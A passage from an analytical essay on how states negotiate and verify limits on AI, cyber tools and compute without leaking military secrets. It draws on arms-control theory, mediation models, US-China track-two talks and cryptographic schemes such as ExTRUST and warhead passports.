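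Biden and Putin agreed that experts from both countries would work out "specific understandings about what's off limits", and this follow-up could have revealed more. Attackers learn nothing new from a pledge to spare "energy", but such a broad pledge is easy to evade. Naming particular substations or models of controller would make it much clearer, but attackers would then learn which equipment the Americans feared losing.

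Some people see this kind of leakage as a reason to talk. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue on AI is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Without it, Chu argued, the United States would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her remarks, reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), included no example of a weakness that earlier talks had exposed. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American AI in the same way. The South China Morning Post published the story, so they may also have read it and become more guarded.

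### When checking compliance gives too much away

Once two states agree on a limit, each wants to check that the other obeys it, and inspectors can learn far more than a delegate would say. Coe and Vaynman argue that this exposure is the main reason arms control is rare. Fear of cheating alone can't explain this, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect everything.

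In the model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to prevent it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers to settle their dispute or does something costly, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and then whether to try to arm. If an attempt succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect it, and inspectors make detection more likely.

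This invented example adds numbers to Coe and Vaynman's general model but leaves out the small discount they apply to future rounds. Two states have 100 points to divide. A conflict would destroy 10, leaving 70 for the monitoring state and 20 for the arming state. With the new weapon, the arming state could count on 80. Each attempt to build it uses 1 point and has a 10% chance of success.

The monitoring state can get 70 points by fighting, so it will pay at most 30 for compliance. If the arming state cheats, it has a 10% chance of getting 80. Otherwise it drops to 20 if the monitoring state detects the attempt, and keeps its 30 if not. When the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth

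0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × [20*d* + 30(1 − *d*)] − 1 = 34 − 9*d*.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to 30, which happens when *d* is 4/9, or about 44%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of *d* the transparency requirement. It is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly. If each attempt had a 15% chance of success, the monitoring state would need to detect about 76% of failed attempts.

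Sometimes satellites and spies can meet the requirement, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, and the arming state has to consider what else the inspectors will see. Suppose what they learn shifts points in a future conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and try to arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 25 points. It will not accept less, so the monitoring state can get at most 75 from a deal. The security requirement is that inspections must not raise the monitoring state's share in a conflict from 70 to more than 75, because it would then rather attack than keep any deal the arming state could accept.

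Suppose the monitoring state can detect 20% of attempts by itself, and more with inspectors. In a country with few secrets near the inspected sites, each extra 10 percentage points of detection might shift 1 point. The leak then reaches the 5-point ceiling at 70% detection, and deterring cheating takes only about 48%, so any level between the two allows a deal. In a country where the same inspections shift 2.5 points, the leak reaches the ceiling at 40%, but deterring cheating takes about 54%. No level of inspection satisfies both states, so there is no deal, even though both would gain from one.

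In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. The model also implies that secrecy is poor evidence of guilt. Their appendix notes that without a deal, everyone already knows the arming state will arm, so its reason for keeping inspectors out is to protect its position in a conflict.

### Iraq, the interwar talks and the Cold War

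Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did so to protect his own life. The Special Security Office, which concealed Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

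Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed to the regime's fears for its safety. In terms of the grid example, the officials assumed that an Iraq without weapons would seldom refuse. But Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out of his bedroom whether or not he had weapons, so the refusals should have changed their estimate very little. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have settled for disarmament.

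The great powers faced the same problem between the world wars. They limited battleships at Washington and London without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and could hardly be hidden. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a government could quickly call up conscripts or convert civilian aircraft. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain would not accept them. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen so low that it relied on other countries not knowing. British ministers worried particularly that France, an ally, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain's refusal concealed a weakness, so a rival that took it as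 a sign of strength would have been wrong.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that they could count from space. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviets refused the inspections that the Americans wanted. The SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute their success to better satellites. Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the military had begun to put them in hardened silos.

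Satellites could lose track of intermediate-range missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into plants that held secrets such as stealth technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed to inspect one production facility, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The result was the INF Treaty of 1987.

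The change of mind in Moscow supports the theory by showing that a milder trade-off can make a deal possible. But it also shows that officials may cite security when they mainly fear embarrassment, which weakens the evidence for severe trade-offs, since much of it consists of what officials said about the risks. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, but nobody can say how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

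### Cyber tools, AI models and compute clusters

Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that helps explain why. Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, a monitor needs to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

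Plants that make nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, so their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But they do little else, and states have been willing to let international inspectors in. Shipyards are full of other secrets, but inspectors don't need to enter them because a battleship looks nothing like a freighter. Prospects are worst for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Daley's example is a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant that may also contain valuable commercial processes.

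| | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What might a close inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Rarely, since security testers and attackers use similar code | Throughout armed forces and the economy | The software flaw itself, and the methods for exploiting others |
| AI models | Rarely, since the same model can write reports or select targets | Increasingly everywhere | Algorithms, trade secrets and possibly a copy of the model |
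| Compute clusters | Partly, since the building is visible but the work inside is not | One cluster may serve companies, scientists and spies | Total computing capacity, bottlenecks and military customers |

Cyber tools and AI models therefore belong in the worst category. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to restrict the use of such technologies than their possession. A ban on attacking power grids, for example, doesn't require states to hand over their code, but a victim can respond only after the damage is done, and only if it can identify the attacker.

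Compute clusters, the data centres full of chips that companies use to train advanced models, are a more promising subject. They need a lot of power and cooling, and their chips come from a few suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification if states concentrate on chips, and Hickey's proposal, modelled on the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart.

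*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could detect most facilities with computing power equal to at least about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, if the owner made no effort to hide them. If the owner tried to hide them, outsiders could not rule out facilities equal to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Even after finding a facility, outsiders would need access to its records or software to determine what it is doing. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) considers that kind of access much harder to arrange and justify, and expects oversight of the most advanced models to remain selective.

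### Why better analysis can make leakage worse

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask which chips each side has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

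One remedy is to release only summaries, such as a regular statement that no run has exceeded the limit. But software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from summaries. A series of summaries may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. As with the two refusals over power grids, these clues may mean little separately, but an analyst can combine them with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published research to reach a confident estimate. The monitor can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with better AI, so a state deciding what to release today has to guess what future systems could infer from it.

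Daley argues that fear of spying creates a feedback loop. The monitored state releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country who dislike the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, because science alone cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union ran into this problem in 1963, when they disagreed over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Stricter checks in turn increase the fear of spying, so a better monitoring system can make an agreement less likely.

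*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) explains why better technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach. Tools that a state can use from outside the other's territory make agreements easier because they don't expose the monitored state any further, as with the satellites used for SALT I. Tools that need the other side's cooperation help only if the monitoring state has "demonstrable control" over them, meaning that it can limit what they collect and prove that it has done so. Providing that proof can be a problem, since it may require the monitoring state to reveal how its equipment works.

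Daley turns this into a design requirement called filterability. It should be possible to separate a state's compliance from everything else the monitor might learn, and the state should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The sensor for the INF Treaty came close to this because it was used to answer a single question about each missile. For AI, Daley wants designers to test how much information a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Cryptography may help keep the answers narrow. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that any system could do this for large training runs against a determined state.

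The feedback loop is also a conjecture, since no state has yet tried such an agreement. The INF talks suggest that governments can escape it. American officials first demanded access to everything but later accepted much less because both sides wanted the treaty, though they knew the Soviets could hide some violations. Daley assumes a similar common interest, and concedes that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to take part.

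Filtering also fails, however good the engineering, when a monitor needs the same information an attacker would use. Vaynman gives the example of an agreement that requires states to reveal the locations of their military bases. The monitor needs the locations to check compliance, but they would also serve as a list of targets in a war. A country that declared its largest AI training sites would face much the same risk.

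## Which negotiating procedures bring out priorities while protecting capabilities?

Long before inspections begin, delegates have to find out what the other side would trade, and their method affects how much they reveal.

### Several offers at once

A delegation can learn its rival's priorities without asking about them. It can present several complete deals together, all of which it values equally, and see which one the rival prefers.

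Suppose state C wants its rival, D, to accept limits on software that picks targets, a ban on intrusions into power grids, and advance notice of AI weapons tests. D would rather accept none of them. Out of 100 points, C assigns 50 to the targeting limits, 30 to the grid ban and 20 to the notices. D assigns 20, 60 and 20 points to avoiding them, in the same order. C offers three packages.

| | Targeting limits | Grid ban | Notice of tests | Worth to C | Worth to D |
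|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | Full | None | Half | 60 | 70 |
| Package 2 | One-fifth | Full | Full | 60 | 16 |
| Package 3 | Three-fifths | Three-fifths | Three-fifths | 60 | 40 |

D prefers Package 1. C now has good reason to think that D mainly wants freedom of action on grids, though D never said so.

C may not realise how much it has revealed in return. If D assumes that the three packages are worth the same to C, it can work out C's weights, because only 50, 30 and 20 add up to 100 and make the packages equal. From the first two packages alone, D could work out only that C values the targeting limits at between about 38 and 56 points. So C would be wise to offer fewer packages than there are issues, or to make them only roughly equal. Its reservation point is safer, since D can't tell how much less than 60 points C would accept.

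D's choice may also hint at its capabilities. Package 1 has no grid ban, so choosing it could raise the same suspicion of a hidden tool as the refusal in the earlier grid example, though less strongly. D could pick Package 3 to avoid suspicion, but would lose 30 points if C believed the choice reflected D's real priorities. D would be more tempted to ask for the best parts of each package, such as the weak targeting limits from Package 2 and the absence of a grid ban from Package 1, so C has to insist that D take a package whole.

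The method also fails if the rival doesn't believe the offers are serious. In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, took two proposals on nuclear arms to Moscow. One called for deep cuts, and the other built on the outline that the two countries had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 and set aside two unresolved issues. The proposals were not designed to be equally good for Carter, but the Soviet response could still have shown which direction Moscow preferred. Instead, the Soviets rejected both. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) is the transcript of a conference where the negotiators met again seventeen years later. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said there that Moscow had seen a new administration that wanted drastic cuts, supported Soviet dissidents and seemed to be changing course on everything, rather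 than two separate proposals.

### One draft, unofficial papers and forbidden effects

In single-text negotiation, a mediator or chair writes one draft, asks each side what is wrong with it, then revises it and asks again. Nobody has to accept anything until the end. American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. The objections reveal priorities, because delegations tend to fight hardest over the clauses that matter most to them, but they can also reveal plans. If a draft says that neither side will plant code in the other's power grid and one delegation wants to add "in peacetime", it probably wants to keep that option for wartime.

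A delegation can object to clauses it doesn't mind, then drop those objections in return for concessions. Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, since the others spend their time correcting it. But a draft can postpone the hardest questions, so that both sides can sign without saying what they would finally accept on them. After the failure in Moscow, the State Department official Leslie Gelb and a colleague worked out a three-part structure for this purpose. A treaty would contain the essence of the Vladivostok agreement, a short-lived protocol would cover the issues that neither side could settle for good, and a statement of principles would point towards the deeper cuts Carter wanted.

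Diplomats also pass each other "non-papers", which carry no letterhead or signature, and ask hypothetical questions such as "What if we dropped the inspections?" Their government can disown such an offer, but the other side still learns that somebody has thought about dropping the inspections, and may treat the idea as a concession already made. A government can also float an offer it does not intend to honour, to see whether the other side would take it.

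It can be hard to tell who an unofficial offer comes from. Before Carter took office, the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman told the Soviets that Carter would seek deep cuts, perhaps of two or three hundred missiles. Dobrynin knew that Harriman did not represent Carter. The Politburo discussed the reports anyway, and Dobrynin received instructions to send messages back through Harriman, who became "like an official channel". One benefit of the conversations was that Vance's proposal for deep cuts did not surprise the Soviets.

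A treaty can also ban a harm instead of the tools that cause it. A ban on cutting off civilians' electricity for more than an hour applies whether the attacker uses an exploit, an AI agent or a bribed engineer. Like other limits on use rather than possession, it doesn't require states to declare their tools, and it still applies when someone invents a new method. The parties do reveal which harms they fear, and the exceptions they request may reveal more. A delegation that wants to raise the threshold to six hours may have a tool that causes short blackouts, or it may be worried about accidents.

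States can evade such a ban by staying just under the threshold or by planting code that does nothing yet. Effects are also a poor guide to the use of military AI. A house bombed by mistake looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target, so the damage alone can't show whether a state followed a rule about how much humans must decide.

### When a mediator helps

Each side can privately tell a mediator what it has and what it wants, and the mediator can then propose terms without passing on what either side said. Two models give different results on whether this works better than direct talks.

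*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) considers a mediator who knows only what the two sides report. In a version of its example, two countries dispute 100 points. Country 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war, which would do it 10 points of damage, so war is worth 30 points to it. The damage to country 2 would be either 10 or 50 points, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. War is therefore worth either 50 or 10 points to country 2.

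Country 1 can demand 50 points, which country 2 will always accept, or 90, which country 2 will accept only if its costs are high. If country 1 demands 90, there is a 50% chance that country 2 refuses and they go to war, which leaves country 1 with 30 points. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 points to country 1 on average, so country 1 chooses it over the certain 50.

Suppose a mediator asks country 2 about its costs. If the mediator will pass the answer on, country 2 will always say its costs are low, hoping that country 1 will then demand only 50. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from the answer and still demands 90. It also demands 90 if the mediator keeps the answer secret.

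Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for a broad class of disputes over hidden costs. The parties can reach any result by talking directly that they could reach with such a mediator, however many private meetings the mediator holds. The proof replaces the mediator with a lottery. Each party announces its costs and a random number, and the two numbers together select one of the settlements that the mediator might have proposed, so neither party can rig the draw alone.

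A reanalysis of data on 688 disputes between states found that mediators who only carried information, with no sources of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. That result may understate these mediators' value if states call in mediators mainly for difficult disputes. Robert Gates did have independent information when he mediated between India and Pakistan in 1990. He used American intelligence and war games to show both governments how much harm a war would do them.

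*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that even a mediator with no outside information can reduce the risk of war. In the paper's model, each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. Suppose two governments dispute 100 points, war destroys 20 of them, and each government has a 50% chance of being strong. If they are equally matched, each expects 40 points from a war. If only one is strong, it expects 64 and its rival 16.

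A strong government would accept an even split with a strong rival, but would rather fight a rival it knew to be weak. So the mediator sometimes keeps it guessing:

- If both report that they are weak, the mediator proposes an even split.
- If only one reports that it is strong, the mediator proposes 64 points for the strong side and 36 for the weak side 69% of the time, and an even split 31% of the time.
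- If both report that they are strong, the mediator proposes an even split 43% of the time and otherwise quits, which leads to war.

When a strong government hears "fifty-fifty", it can work out a 58% chance that its rival is also strong. Fighting would then be worth about 50 points (0.58 × 40 + 0.42 × 64), so the government has nothing to gain by refusing.

Weak governments also become more willing to tell the truth, because the rival will not always learn that they are weak. The mediator can then quit less often and still deter lying. With these numbers, the chance of war is 14%. It would be at least 21% if both sides honestly announced their strength to each other instead, and 25% if any two strong governments always fought.

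Hörner and colleagues explain that the two models differ because of what is kept secret in each. In Fey and Ramsay's model, the secret is what war would cost one side, which doesn't affect what the other side would gain by fighting. Hiding that cost from the other side therefore can't make it accept a deal that it would otherwise refuse. In *Mediation and Peace*, the secret is strength, which determines what both sides would get from a war. A strong government may therefore accept an even split only because it doesn't know that its rival is weak.

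This suggests that a mediator may be more useful for protecting capabilities than for drawing out priorities. How much a government minds losing its freedom to attack grids mostly affects its own payoffs, whereas having a working exploit also affects what its rival can expect from a conflict. But Fey and Ramsay compare only the parties' deals, not what the parties know afterwards. In the lottery that replaces the mediator, each party tells the other its true costs, so a government that expects to face the same rival again next year may prefer a mediator even if the deal is no better.

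The mediator in *Mediation and Peace* must also be impartial, keep secrets and be willing to quit. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting. A diplomat who has both sides' reports and sees a deal that might prevent a war would find that commitment hard to keep. A mediator who knew both sides' cyber weaknesses would also be an obvious target for spies.

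*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models parties that gradually learn what a settlement is worth to them through repeated private meetings with the mediator. In that model the meetings always lead to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. The assumption of gradual learning may be realistic for a government that has not yet asked its utilities and intelligence agencies what a grid pledge would be worth.

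A powerful state may refuse mediation and set the rules itself. *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation* (Leventoğlu, 2011) shows that the state's choice of rules can reveal what it knows. If it has private information about the balance of power, it may signal its strength by choosing a procedure that carries some risk of war, which a weaker state would be afraid to do.

### How talks affect the decision to arm

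All these models start with an existing dispute. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds an earlier stage in which each side secretly decides whether to arm. In the example of the strong and weak governments, if a government loses 9 points by arming, each arms half the time when it expects no talks.

Suppose direct talks let one in eleven pairs of strong governments settle instead of fighting. Arming is then less dangerous, so more governments arm. That produces more pairs of strong governments, and the overall risk of war rises.

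| Procedure | Chance of war if each side arms 50% of the time | How often each side arms once it expects the procedure | Resulting chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks | 23% | 55% | 27.5% |
| Confidential mediation | 14% | 44% | 17% |

Mediation has the opposite effect because it improves what a weak government can expect, which reduces the temptation to arm.

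The warning about direct talks applies only when the cost of arming is moderate. With these numbers, that means a narrow range of about 8.2 to 9.9 points. The model also assumes that rivals cannot see each other arm, which is much more realistic for a stockpile of exploits than for a large data centre.

### American numbers for Soviet missiles

According to Dobrynin, Soviet diplomats in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, avoided disclosing their forces by never volunteering a figure for their own nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one, then said yes or no and occasionally added or subtracted something. The negotiators also used American names for the Soviet weapons.

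This arrangement let the Soviets learn how much American intelligence could detect. If the Americans had missed some missiles, the Soviets could also have left the mistake uncorrected.

The secrecy extended to the Soviets' own diplomats. Dobrynin recalled that the Foreign Ministry never really discussed nuclear doctrine with the General Staff, and that what its diplomats knew about nuclear war came from American sources. Diplomats who don't know military secrets can't reveal them, but they also can't explain what the military most needs. Dobrynin said that as a result the Soviets "did not really discuss the balance of interests". They counted missiles and insisted on having as many as the Americans. Yet a trade might have been possible, because the Soviets feared the quality of American weapons while the Americans feared the number of heavy Soviet missiles.

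The practice changed with SALT II. The treaty, signed in June 1979, came with an agreed data base in which each side stated its own numbers. The Soviet Union listed 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine-launched missiles and 156 heavy bombers. Dobrynin's claim that the Soviets had not named a figure "a single time" is therefore too strong, and he admitted in the same remarks that he was exaggerating. His account is more credible for the earlier talks, although he was recalling them many years later.

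The Americans probably learned little from the totals that they did not already know from their satellites. But the totals gave both sides a common starting point for judging later changes, without revealing where each missile was or how well it worked. The US Senate never ratified the treaty (Nazarkin, 2021). The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first in this process to require an exchange of full and detailed data on the weapons it covered, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction* by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies.

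Outsiders can often estimate the size of large AI data centres, so one government could start by proposing a figure for the other's data centres, which the other would then correct. This method is of little use for exploits, because a rival has no satellite photographs on which to base a first estimate.

### What people say in unofficial US-China talks

In track-two diplomacy, experts and former officials meet without representing their governments. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings explore ideas instead of policies, and that governments have "total deniability" about the results.

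DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes what appears to be a separate series of US-China talks. It draws on accounts from two participants, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior US official. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The organisers gave the countries invented names, such as "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", so participants could discuss a deadly malfunction without admitting that their own weapons might malfunction.

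The participants soon agreed that nobody would believe a government that called such a death an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The former official said this convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough. The group then discussed how to test military AI and how a country should investigate an accident. Neither side was likely to let in the other's investigators, so they worked on standards for countries to investigate their own accidents.

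They had more trouble with definitions. Shanahan said the two sides were talking past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also wanted precise definitions, so each wrote its own glossary of AI terms. Brookings added the latest entry to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in January 2026. Parallel glossaries show where the two sides differ without requiring either to give way. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), track-two participants had not agreed on a shared glossary as of October 2025, and the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define.

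Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, look for subjects that experts can discuss without exposing their countries' AI capabilities. They focus on the risks that experts might pass on know-how that helps a rival build more powerful systems, or disclose how advanced their own country's systems are when their government wants that kept secret. A participant might reveal this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while discussing a related subject, such as which research areas a country is investing in. They consider it safer to talk about regulation, possible routes to an AI catastrophe, and "red lines" that no developer should cross. Some technical safety advice is riskier, because methods that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful to a rival's armed forces.

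The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was sure that somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans. The official was relaxed about this, saying that they wanted to pass on information and that a report through Chinese intelligence would get there faster. Information also reached the US government through the American team, which met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

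These accounts show that people with close ties to both governments could discuss accidents, definitions and testing in some detail, but not that either government disclosed its priorities. Given Edelman's point about deniability, a Chinese expert who seems flexible on an issue may be passing on a hint from Beijing or just giving a personal opinion. At one meeting in Shanahan's series, a Chinese official said that a "75% safety level" would do, and that it might result in "one dead American". The former official thought this might have been a joke, so it is very weak evidence about what the Chinese military would accept.

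Outsiders also can't tell whether anything sensitive leaked, since the people who would know have good reason not to say. If few technical secrets leaked, that may be because few participants knew any. China-US Focus notes that most participants in track-two talks on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few from industry.

It is also unclear how much the talks achieved. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 without track-two dialogues. This may be true, but participants have an interest in believing it, and both governments had other reasons to discuss AI by then. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, but that doesn't prove the unofficial talks were useless.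 Ryan Hass, another American in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says some meetings seem to produce nothing and others a sudden advance.

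## Can cryptography compare secrets without revealing them?

Every procedure described so far requires a government to reveal something to its rival, a mediator or an unofficial go-between. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without revealing them to anyone.

Suppose states E and F are negotiating over four subjects. E ranks them, from most to least important, as targeting software, power grids, satellites and weapons tests. F ranks them as power grids, satellites, targeting software and weapons tests. They could trade any pair that they rank in opposite orders. For example, E could get its way on targeting software and F on power grids.

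To check that pair, each state writes down a secret digit, which is 1 if it ranks grids above targeting software and 0 if it doesn't. E has 0 and F has 1. Each state then splits its digit into two parts, which are the same if the digit is 0 and different if it is 1. It tosses a coin to choose between the two possible splits. E splits its 0 into 1 and 1, keeps one part and sends the other to F. F splits its 1 into 1 and 0, keeps the 1 and sends the 0 to E.

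E now holds a 1 and a 0, which differ, so it announces 1. F holds two 1s, which match, so it announces 0. The announcements differ, which means the secret digits differ too, and the states can trade. The part that F received from E was as random as a coin toss, so F could learn nothing from it alone. The states can check whether two digits differ without further messages, but they need more messages to check whether both are 1. Computers can build any calculation out of these two operations.

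The method hides everything except what the parties can work out from the result, so they have to choose carefully which result to compute. If the computers listed every pair that E and F could trade, E could combine the list with its own ranking and reconstruct F's entire ranking. If the computers named only one such pair, chosen at random, 12 of F's 24 possible rankings would remain possible. With only two subjects, even a yes-or-no answer reveals the other side's ranking.

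Multi-party computation achieves what a perfectly discreet mediator would, without a mediator for spies to target. But it doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. In the earlier example, A weights nuclear command and grids 8 to 2, while B weights them 3 to 7. Suppose a program picks the deal that gives both sides the highest equal number of points. If both are honest, each gets about 7.3. If B instead submits weights of 6 and 4, B's true score rises to 7.9 and A's falls to 5.7. In open talks, A might later notice that B's behaviour didn't fit its claims, but here A never sees those claims. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem also still applies.

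### Finding exploits that two states both hold

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to stockpiles of exploits. A state learns which of its exploits some other participant also has, while the rest of each list stays hidden. The paper assumes that states know an unfixed flaw endangers their own networks too. If a rival has the same exploit, that rival may already have protected itself, so a state loses less by reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

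The computers can match two entries only if both states describe the same flaw in the same way. ExTRUST therefore leaves out free text and builds an identifier from three items: the standard category of the weakness, the standard name of the affected product, and the name of the faulty function within the program. A flaw that affects several products gets a separate identifier for each.

Two different flaws of the same type in the same function would get the same identifier, so a state might give up an exploit that nobody else had. Adding more detail to the identifier would prevent this, but two analysts would be more likely to describe one flaw differently and miss a real match. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches to false ones, because false matches would soon drive states away. They had not tested whether experts working separately would produce the same identifier for the same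 flaw.

Their first prototype put the identifiers on a shared ledger after running them through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. This wasn't safe, because a state could hash every plausible identifier on its own computers, compare the codes with those on the ledger and discover other states' exploits without anyone noticing.

In the final design, the codes go into a joint computation instead:

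- Each state sorts its list and fills it up to a common length with random entries, so the others can't see how many exploits it has.
- It attaches two secret labels to each entry, one meaning "only I have this" and the other "somebody else has it too".
- The computation merges the lists, compares neighbouring entries and publishes the correct label for each one, in shuffled order.

Everyone sees the labels, but only the state that wrote a label knows what it means. A state can learn that another participant has the same exploit, but it can't tell which one unless there are only two participants.

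The states set a common length for their lists by first computing the size of the longest one. If there are only two states, the one with fewer exploits would learn exactly how many its rival has. The states would avoid this leak by agreeing on a generous fixed length in advance.

The threat model is severe. It assumes that all the participants but one may be working together and breaking the rules, for example by submitting lists in the wrong order. The others can detect this and expel the cheat. Reinhold and colleagues estimated how long a run would take, in minutes:

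| Exploits per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

Even eight hours would be acceptable for a check that states run once a week. But the team timed a random calculation of the same size instead of the real comparison, and ran it on five servers with simulated network delays. The figures therefore show only that the workload is manageable.

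They had also wanted any state to be able to check for matches at any time without the others' help. The final design does not allow this, because a state that could run checks alone could also test guesses alone, as it could with the ledger. As a result, a state can stop the system by not taking part.

A faster option would have been trusted hardware, a sealed area inside a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see or change it. Intel has built such areas into many of its chips. Reinhold and colleagues rejected it because every state would have to trust that the country making the chips had not put in a back door. In ExTRUST, each state can run its part on machines it chose.

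The system does not check that a state has the exploits on its list. A state with no exploits could guess at 500 flaws, such as a memory error in a particular function of a common grid controller. If one matched, it would learn that somebody had found a flaw there, and its engineers could start looking. Reinhold and colleagues describe this kind of probing as an attack on the ledger version, but hiding the lists does not prevent it. A match also does not oblige anyone to report the flaw, so a state could quietly protect its own networks and keep the exploit for use against others.

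### Sealed records of nuclear warheads

Other cryptographic tools can catch some false statements. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "warhead passport" that would let the United States and Russia track each other's warheads without learning where they all are.

The passport relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A state hashes a piece of data together with a secret random number and hands over the resulting code. The other side can't read the data or guess it by hashing every likely answer, because it doesn't know the random number. If the state later reveals the data and the number, the other side can hash them again and confirm that the data is unchanged.

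Whenever a warhead is moved, is repaired or has a part replaced, its owner makes an entry with the date, location, operation, staff and other details. Each entry also includes the code of that warhead's previous entry. The owner seals each detail separately and sends one code for the whole entry. Changing an old entry would therefore invalidate every later code for that warhead. The recipient can't tell which warhead an entry is about, or even how many warheads there are.

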